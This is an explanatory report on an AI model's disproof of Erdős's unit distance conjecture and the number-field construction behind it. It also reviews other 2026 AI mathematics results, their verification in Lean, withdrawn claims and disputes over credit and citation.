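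Erdős conjectured that his grid was close to the best arrangement. He thought n points have at most n^(1+o(1)) unit distances, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. If so, for any fixed exponent above 1, even 1.0001, the maximum eventually stays below n to that power. A disproof requires a fixed number δ above zero and larger and larger sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. According to Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, Erdős sometimes made the stronger claim that his own bound had the best possible form.

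People's beliefs before the disproof are well documented. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995. In the companion paper he wrote with colleagues to explain and assess the result, Noga Alon calls the conjecture the common belief and says he thinks every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April 2026, a month before the announcement.

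Mathematicians believed the conjecture partly because nobody had improved on the grid in 80 years. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) contrasts this with the extensive progress on a related question, how few different distances n points can have. But Bloom suspects that most people who worked on unit distances tried to prove Erdős right. If so, the lack of a better arrangement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because few people had seriously looked for one.

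Mathematicians had also studied other norms, or ways of measuring distance. Morrison notes in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* that Alon, Bucić and Sauermann proved that for most norms in the plane, n points have at most about n log₂ n unit distances. A few norms allow many more. For example, if the distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical gaps, n points split evenly between two short vertical columns one unit apart have about n²/4 unit distances. Ordinary distance was also known to be unusual, because Erdős's grid has far more than n log₂ n unit distances for large n. The theorem about most norms was therefore limited evidence about the ordinary one.

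Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, describes another reason in the companion paper. If no distance can occur more than about n times, then the roughly n²/2 pairs of points must have nearly n different distances between them. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved this consequence, and Gowers had taken their theorem as a sign that someone would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture as well. The conjecture turned out to be false, even though this consequence of it is true.

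### Erdős's grid

On a grid of whole-number points, a step of a units across and b units up has squared length a² + b². To get many unit distances, one chooses a squared length that many different steps share, then shrinks the grid until those steps have length 1. Eight steps have squared length 5, because 5 = 1² + 2², the 1 and 2 can be swapped, and each can be positive or negative. Sixteen steps have squared length 65, which equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and 32 steps have squared length 1,105.

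The numbers double because of how these lengths factorise. The point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. If a and b are whole numbers, this is called a Gaussian integer, and its squared length is (a + bi)(a − bi). Some ordinary primes factorise among the Gaussian integers:

- 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
- 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)
- 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i)

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a step of squared length 65. For instance, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, while (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime doubles the number of choices, and each result can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so a product of t different primes gives 4 × 2^t steps. The primes must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, since primes such as 3 and 7 don't factorise in this way.

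Longer steps need a larger grid. The table counts the pairs on two square grids, one with 256 points and one with 10,000.

| Squared length | Prime factors | Steps | Pairs on a 16 × 16 grid | Pairs on a 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 840 | 38,808 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 | 912 | 72,144 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | 0 | 98,176 |

On the smaller grid, none of the 32 steps for 1,105 fits. On the larger one they give the most pairs of the three. (Repeating a prime can also help. Understanding AI points out that 25, which is 5 × 5 and has 12 steps, gives 976 pairs on the 16 × 16 grid.)

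As the grid grows, it has room for more primes, but each new prime is larger than the last and lengthens the steps by more. A grid of n points has room for about log n / log log n primes. Each point then has roughly n^(0.69/log log n) neighbours at distance 1, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The number of neighbours grows without limit, but the exponent falls, from about 0.21 when n is a trillion to 0.09 when n is 10^1000.

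### Fixed primes and larger number fields

Erdős used increasingly many primes in a single number system, whereas the new construction uses a fixed set of primes in increasingly large number systems.

These systems are number fields, which extend the fractions by adding solutions of polynomial equations. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2, because specifying a + bi takes one fraction for a and another for b. Every number field has its own version of the whole numbers, called its algebraic integers.

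In a field of degree 2f, a suitable prime splits completely into 2f factors, which come in f pairs like 2 + i and 2 − i. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations for one prime and 2^(tf) for t primes. With three primes, the Gaussian integers (f = 1) allow eight combinations, while a field with f = 10 allows more than a billion.

The rest of the construction turns these combinations into points in the plane:

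1. In many number fields the factors of a prime are ideals, which are sets of numbers that stand in for factors the field lacks. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, called the class number. If two combinations are in the same class, comparing them gives an actual number in the field.
2. Some class must contain at least 2^(tf) divided by the class number of these combinations. Comparing them gives at least that many numbers of absolute value exactly 1. Each is a possible step of length 1.
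3. The algebraic integers form a regular lattice in a space with f complex coordinates. The construction takes a finer copy of this lattice and keeps only the points inside a window of fixed width.
4. It then keeps one coordinate of each point and discards the others. One complex coordinate is a point in the plane, and two lattice points that differ by one of the steps land exactly one unit apart.

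The fields are CM fields, in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Each step therefore moves a lattice point by only one unit in each coordinate, and enough of the steps end inside the window.

Both the number of points and the number of neighbours per point now grow exponentially with f. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are n = 1,000^f points and each has 2^f neighbours at distance 1. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 neighbours whatever f is, and the number of pairs at distance 1 grows like n^1.1. In Erdős's grid, the exponent falls toward 1 as n grows.

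The hard part is finding fields that allow this. The class number must not grow so fast that it cancels the gain in step 2, and the lattice must not become too sparse. Both depend on the field's discriminant, which must grow no faster than exponentially with the degree. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of fields with this property, each field containing the one before. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown, for a different purpose, how to make chosen primes split completely in every field of a tower. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the paper with the original proof, uses such towers with a fixed set of primes.

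The original proof showed that a suitable δ exists but did not calculate it. In their shorter version, Alon and colleagues used a single prime, 101, repeatedly and obtained a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Sawin then tightened each step and showed that, for arbitrarily large n, some arrangements have more than n^1.014 unit-distance pairs. With that exponent, the average number of neighbours per point rises by about 1 per cent each time the number of points doubles.

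The advantage over the grid appears only for enormous sets, so counting distances in small examples would not have revealed that the conjecture was false. A rough comparison of the two formulas suggests that Sawin's bound overtakes Erdős's when n has about 10²¹ digits. Understanding AI shows a similar arrangement small enough to draw, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

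The upper limit of n^(4/3) still stands. The true exponent lies between 1.014 and 1.333, so the new result settles Erdős's conjecture but not his original question.

### How the model found the proof

OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The company says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or directed it towards this problem in particular. Sawin reports that Lijie Chen of OpenAI used the model to obtain the proof, and that Chen's colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked it.

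According to a footnote in the companion paper, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the exposition before publication.

OpenAI also published an account of the model's reasoning, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, though its abstract states that it is a rewritten summary. The summary begins with the stronger form of the conjecture and treats both a proof and a disproof as possible answers. This suggests that the prompt did not tell the model which to look for.

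In the summary, the model tries many arrangements and finds that most are worse than the grid. One arrangement starts with d unit steps in unrelated directions and includes every point reachable by using each step at most once. This gives n = 2^d points and about ½ n log₂ n pairs at unit distance. Placing several copies of a good arrangement side by side doesn't help, because the number of points rises while the number of neighbours per point stays the same. The model also finds that none of the known methods it considers can prove an upper limit below n^(4/3).

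It then reasons that the best arrangement for any n can be built from algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree. It had treated the high degree as an obstacle, but now considers whether it could be a source of counterexamples, and writes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." It still expresses doubt that the idea will work, because a field of higher degree offers more steps, but the window must limit more coordinates at once, and the extra points might cancel the gain.

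Arul Shankar, a number theorist who co-wrote the companion paper, noticed that a significant majority of the model's thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample. He thinks this reflects good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, a tendency to attempt constructions, or some mixture of these. We can't tell which from the chain of thought. A model that prefers constructions on every problem would look insightful on this one because the conjecture happened to be false. Shankar also observed that the model moved quickly from idea to idea until it reached the crucial one, then worked out the proof methodically.

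After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computation. With the most computation, the internal model succeeded about half the time, according to Understanding AI. That is a high rate for a problem that had been open for 80 years. But OpenAI already knew the model could solve this problem, so the test doesn't show how often it would succeed on other open problems.

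Understanding AI also reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. GPT-5.5 was already available to the public.

Before the announcement, OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians to verify the proof, Scientific American reported. The company had reason to be careful, because one of its executives had withdrawn a claim about other Erdős problems in October 2025, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked because he knew the number theory involved, quickly convinced himself that the proof was correct. Victor Wang, who also co-wrote the companion paper, thought it helped that the whole argument fits in a few pages for readers who know graduate-level number theory. He suspected that people would have been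 less willing to check a longer proof.

### Why mathematicians had missed it

Bloom lists four conditions that a person would have had to meet to find the disproof. A good mathematician had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a statement Erdős had often said he believed, and think other number fields were worth exploring. They also had to know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory that supplies the towers, to see that existing results could finish the argument. Each condition is plausible on its own, but few people met all four.

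The second condition was a matter of belief, and Gowers tried to estimate how much it mattered. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" is a very short hint. It conveys one bit of information if proof and disproof seem equally likely, but more if the expert expects the conjecture to be true. For an expert who gives a disproof a 5 per cent chance, it conveys about 4.3 bits. Gowers had thought a little about the problem himself, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

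Gowers thinks that after one more general hint, an expert could get from Erdős's grid to other number fields. Sawin suggested to him that the next useful hint would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole series of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one needed for Guth and Katz's theorem on distinct distances. He admits that he is speculating, and nobody has measured either series.

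This is also why Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture. He had misheard the news and thought the model had proved it, and he expected a proof to require a major new idea. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He could more easily imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He still called the result a milestone and would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

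Sawin explains why the right approach looked hopeless even to someone who tried number fields. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and let the window grow. He calculated that this gives a bound of the same form as Erdős's for any field. Someone who tested fields of degree 4 and then 6 would see no improvement and would reasonably conclude that the choice of field doesn't matter. The bound improves only when the window stays the same size and the degree increases.

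Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had come close. Boris Alexeev had suggested looking for a counterexample in a changing family of fields, and Tsimerman briefly tried families of bounded degree. He also thought of increasing the degree but found this "very scary". There are many ways to set up such a construction, intuition is a poor guide, and the work often leads nowhere. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage here because they can explore difficult approaches for longer without being overwhelmed.

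Litt offers two more general explanations for why a well-known problem can have a short solution that nobody has found. People may have anchored on a wrong belief about the answer, or the solution may need ideas from a field that most of them don't know. He finds both uncomfortable because they suggest that mathematics has missed some good results through specialisation.

Melanie Matchett Wood draws a different conclusion from the same facts. She believes that if the companion paper's authors, or people with the same expertise, had worked together a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in no more time than they spent on the AI's proof. But she adds that without the AI's claim, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group or to join it.

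Nobody can test Wood's claim directly. Tsimerman's failed attempt counts slightly against it, but he worked on the problem only briefly. Sawin's account also counts against it, because a group that began with the natural generalisation would have met the same discouraging result. However, Wood's imaginary group would already have known to look for a counterexample, and GPT-5.5 needed only a small hint, which suggests that knowing the right direction mattered a great deal. If Wood is right, the model's main contribution was to pursue a possibility that experts had judged too unlikely to be worth their time.

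Wood also warns against judging AI from this success alone. The announcement leaves out the times AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong, which many of the authors had seen for themselves. OpenAI did not say how many problems in its collection the model had failed to solve. Litt notes that the best autonomous results so far have come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Someone who hears only about the solved problems will overestimate how reliable the systems are.

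Her other complaint is that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about ideal classes, for example, and Hendrik Lenstra had used infinite towers of fields to construct codes. Readers would assume that a human author who left out such work had never seen it, but they can't assume this about a language model, which is in some sense familiar with all of it. Wang also asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to use their papers for a headline result, possibly with large financial consequences.

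Mathematicians had taken lattices from infinite towers before, but mostly for problems in many dimensions. Shankar says that number theorists in some areas often fix a prime and vary the field, but that using a tower of increasing degree is much less common, especially for a problem in a fixed number of dimensions. He calls the argument very "human" and extremely ingenious. Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid. He gives a "moderated yes" when asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better. They have learned that number theory matters more to such questions than they had suspected, but the disproof contains no powerful new geometric tool.

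### A human disproof with the same idea

By 31 May, eleven days after the announcement, mathematicians had used number fields of growing degree to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures. Bloom (2026) discusses the two counterexamples together in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*.

The sum-product conjecture is about how addition and multiplication interact. Adding pairs of numbers from a set of four, including a number to itself, gives at most ten different sums, and multiplying them gives at most ten different products. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven sums and nine products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has ten sums and seven products. Erdős conjectured that every large set A has either at least |A|^(2−o(1)) sums or at least that many products, where |A| is the size of the set. This is close to the maximum possible.

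In *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) constructed arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers with at most |A|^(2−c) sums and at most that many products, for a fixed c above zero. They started from a known example that multiplies a short run of powers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, by a run of consecutive whole numbers. The powers reduce the number of products and the consecutive numbers reduce the number of sums, but powers become sparse so quickly that the saving is too small to disprove the conjecture.

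They replaced the powers with units, which are algebraic integers whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers. For instance, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. In a field of high degree, units are much more plentiful than powers of a single number, and multiplying two of them gives another unit. They also replaced the consecutive whole numbers with a box of algebraic integers. In a field of degree d, this reduces the number of products by a factor of at least 2^d. The set grows exponentially with d, so the reduction is a fixed power of the set's size, as in the unit distance construction.

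The constant c is tiny, about 0.00000087 in a version of the argument with explicit constants. The conjecture also remains open for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest, because the construction needs fields whose degree increases with the size of the set.

This disproof was almost entirely human work. Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to reconsider using number fields of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested a short proof of one lemma, which replaced a more complicated result. Once experts had a reason to look for counterexamples of this kind, they quickly found another, which supports part of Wood's argument. But this doesn't show that they would have found the first one without help.

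Sawin tried to apply the same idea to unit distances in three dimensions and to the distinct distances problem, and found serious obstacles in both. For unit distances in the plane, each split prime multiplies the number of available steps. In the other two problems, a small prime increases the relevant count only slightly, too little to offset what is lost in finding suitable fields.

### A simpler version and a formal proof

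In July, Terence Tao published *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (Tao, 2026), in which he aimed to find the shortest route to the constructions and put them in a common framework. He describes an intermediate result, found with the help of the AI model Mythos, that needs less number theory and gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs. The exponent still tends to 1 as n grows, so this result does not disprove the conjecture that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)). But it gives more pairs than Erdős's grid, which disproves his stronger claim that the grid's bound had the best possible form.

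Tao thinks mathematics is suffering from "proof indigestion", as The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports. AI systems produce and verify proofs faster than people can understand and explain them. He considers a problem really solved only when someone can give a talk about the solution and answer questions. The unit distance proof passed this test quickly because nine mathematicians were willing to study and write about it.

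A computer check took a little longer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long argued for formal proof, described its progress in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on his blog, Xena (2026). On 26 May he heard from Logical Intelligence, a company whose system had translated OpenAI's paper into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The translation proved that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of class field theory, but it did not prove the theorem itself. A human proof of that theorem runs to more than 100 pages, and Buzzard wrote that in 2025 formalising this part of the theory had seemed like a fantasy.

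On 26 June Alexeev, who works at OpenAI and had earlier encouraged Tsimerman to look for a counterexample, announced a complete formal proof. He had guided Sol, a newer OpenAI model, to write 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Lean's main library of mathematics has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write. Buzzard found some of the generated code horrible and some decent. He ran it in an isolated environment, since Lean files can contain harmful commands, and found that it proved difficult theorems in class field theory.

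The formal proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what Erdős meant. In Morrison's formal version, for example, the definition of distance needs care, because Lean's built-in distance for pairs of numbers is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. With that distance, two columns of points can have about n²/4 unit distances. Lean would accept a proof of the resulting statement, even though that statement would be an easy fact about a different problem.

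## Other mathematical claims, confirmed and withdrawn

Few AI results in mathematics contradict a belief as well documented as mathematicians' belief in the unit distance conjecture. Some settle questions on which mathematicians had no shared view, and others repeat answers published decades ago.

### Counterexamples in July 2026

On 11 July 2026, Kevin Buzzard received a message that OpenAI's Sol had answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck, a founder of modern algebraic geometry. The question extends a basic fact about finite groups. In a group with n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the identity, the element that has no effect. On a clock face, for example, adding the same number of hours 12 times always leads back to the starting hour.

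A group scheme is a group defined by polynomial equations. Its order corresponds to the number of elements in an ordinary group, but the equations can carry information that a list of elements would miss. Grothendieck asked whether combining n copies of any element of a finite group scheme of order n always gives the identity, as it does in an ordinary group with n elements. Pierre Deligne proved that it does in commutative group schemes, where a combined with b equals b combined with a. Sol found a group scheme of order 4 in which combining four copies of an element does not always give the identity.

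Buzzard had a 12-page PDF of the argument, but he replied that he wouldn't read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line Lean proof written by Anthropic's model Fable. He scanned it for harmful commands and ran it on his laptop. In less than five minutes he confirmed that the proof compiled, that the theorem said a counterexample exists, and that the theorem's statement used only concepts from Lean's main library. The last check guarded against mismatched definitions, which were also a risk in the formal unit distance proof.

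His post of 20 July also describes a counterexample to a claim that came from AI models rather than the mathematical literature. Buzzard had asked the models to write an exposition of the theory of these group schemes. The makers of Logos, a formalisation tool, told him that one claim in it was false, and they had an explicit counterexample. The models had described a standard construction wrongly, and Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read the text.

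The order-4 example settled a question that Grothendieck had asked. Buzzard reports no prevailing opinion about the answer, so there is little evidence that the example overturned a consensus.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. A polynomial map sends each point to a new one, whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume around each point, and the map is reversible near any point where the determinant isn't zero. According to the conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map. This is true in one dimension, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

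*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) sets out Alpöge's map, which sends the point (x, y, z) to (u, v, w):

- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The sums for v and w are both 0.

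Any mathematician can check the rest by hand, as The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* points out. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. In November the two-dimensional case was still open, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

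It is harder to establish what mathematicians had believed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* defines a conjecture as an idea that mathematicians believe to be true, but this definition is about conjectures in general, and people can doubt a conjecture they work on. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, wondered whether most mathematicians had been trying to prove or disprove this conjecture. He asked Claude, which replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

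The third counterexample, which Dmitry Rybin announced on 22 July, concerns flows through a network. Suppose a depot supplies several customers, and the cheapest plan splits each order across several routes. If every order must instead travel by a single route, some links will carry more than before. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved in 1999 that one can always choose the routes so that no link's load rises by more than the size of the largest order. The counterexample disproves Goemans's stronger conjecture, that one could do this without raising the total cost, but does not affect the 1999 theorem.

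*A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks Rybin's network in Isabelle. The network has seven junctions, nine one-way links and three orders, the largest of size 15. The split plan costs 58. Any single-route plan that respects the limit on extra load must use at least two routes that cost 30 each, so it costs at least 60.

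Ramos and colleagues note that recent work still treated the cost version as a central open question. On the forum Tildes, skybrian quotes a mathematician who had spent many weeks trying both to prove and to disprove the conjecture, and who thought almost every expert on network flows had considered it. This is good evidence that people cared about the conjecture, but a mathematician who tried both was not sure it was true.

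### Forgotten answers and false alarms

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

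Two months later, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price made a similar mistake in good faith. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Erdős Problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own before any person had. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said he had fallen for this twice, and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

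By 4 January he and Price had obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro to Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. A separate AI tool, Aristotle, verified the solution's logic, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

Recovering a forgotten answer can correct only the belief that a problem is open. A Lean check would not have exposed the mistake about Problem 333, because a proof can be valid without being new. Only a literature search can expose such a mistake, and the relevant paper may not mention Erdős. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that had solved Problem 1089 without its author realising.

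### How many problems the systems tried

The successes make more sense beside the number of attempts.

| Test | Problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 conjectures marked open on Bloom's site | 4 solved, older solutions found for 9 more |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 open Erdős problems | 9 solved |
| First Proof, second batch, June 2026 | 10 research-level questions | 6 or 7 basically right, for the best model |
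| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results |

In DeepMind's January run, the system found new solutions for about 0.6 per cent of the problems and more than twice as many existing ones. In May the rate of new solutions was 2.5 per cent. It isn't clear how much of the rise reflects a better system, because the second run included only problems that somebody had already written in formal logic. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues had their agents write proofs in Lean, which removes most doubt about the nine successes. The cost was a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for every attempt, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution.

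Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports the result of the second batch of First Proof, a test built from pieces of proofs that mathematicians have already completed. The best model did far better on this batch than DeepMind's systems did on Erdős problems, but the test's questions are certain to be answerable because their proofs are known, while an open problem may be too hard for anyone to solve.

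OpenAI's figures are not enough to calculate a success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published only the results it considered significant. Some are partial solutions, and a group can also include consequences or alternative proofs of its main result. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9 per cent, but the share of problems the model fully solved could be higher or lower.

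In August 2026, OpenAI announced an earlier set of ten results by Astra, then an unreleased model, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Astra also wrote a Lean proof for each. One result disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, a longstanding claim that a certain algebraic object determines each group in a particular class. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried.

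The company had also said that no one had made progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. A Lean proof cannot settle this kind of dispute, because Lean checks only whether an argument is valid, not where its ideas came from.

Even a low success rate changed how some people work. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Wouter van Doorn, who does mathematics alongside a customer-service job, told Quanta Magazine that current systems are clearly better at mathematics than he is. He continues because he enjoys it, and he finds his final proofs simpler and more general than ChatGPT's.

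### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by an internal system that a blow-up can happen.

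The fluid in the proof starts at rest, and a smooth external force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches out, speeding up as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. The prize rules permit a force in the two versions of the problem that require proof of a breakdown. The other two, which require proof that flows stay smooth, assume no force, so the result doesn't show whether an unforced flow can break down.

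OpenAI assigned the smooth and breakdown versions to separate groups of AI agents, so its prompts didn't commit the whole system to one answer. The successful group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

Ten years earlier, the result would have contradicted expert opinion. At that time "nobody believed there was a singularity", Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Opinion began to shift after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blow-up inside a cylinder in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Further results led mathematicians to suspect that Navier–Stokes flows could blow up too. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa then built singular solutions from infinitely many layers, but with a force that wasn't smooth. The remaining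 step was to make the force smooth. So people had already overturned most of the old belief before the AI system proved it wrong.

The proof's correctness looks fairly secure. Astra took 17 hours to formalise it in Lean, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem. A mismatch is a real risk. In January 2026, Skrivan and Chow (2026) discussed an earlier Lean claim about Navier–Stokes on a forum for Lean users, and Skrivan noticed that its definition of a smooth solution required an equality that could never hold. That makes it trivial to prove that no smooth solution exists, whatever the equations are.

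NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that by 22 September mathematicians believed OpenAI's proof was technically correct but were struggling to learn anything from its 166 pages. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

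The credit is also in dispute. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used OpenAI's models among others. Buckmaster suggested that the company or its agents might have benefited from that work. OpenAI denies seeing it, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising the company for rushing out the result without taking the time to write it up properly or cite earlier research.

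### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. For the rest, readers have to rely on the model's prose and OpenAI's own checks.

Those checks soon found mistakes, and the day after publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

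Independent checking has been slower. Buzzard looked at 30 number theory manuscripts, thought seven were relevant, and found that only one of the seven had a Lean proof. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the group's role is to advise on how to release the work.

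Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also says people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true without showing how many attempts the model needed or how much help it had. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

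Some of the most celebrated claims agree with what mathematicians already expected. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a function called zeta never equals zero at a point whose real part is above 1/2. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker statement, that zeta has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who had done this would instantly win a Fields Medal. The manuscripts also contain claimed proofs of a special case of the Hodge conjecture and of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

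Two other claims would contradict earlier beliefs if they hold up. The first concerns Hadwiger's conjecture in graph theory, which says that if a network needs t colours so that no two linked points match, deleting and merging parts of it can always produce t points that are all linked to one another. The second is that enormous whole numbers can be multiplied faster than a limit that very few people had expected anyone to break. These descriptions come from a thread of popular summaries that thezvi reproduces, which is weak evidence of what specialists believed.

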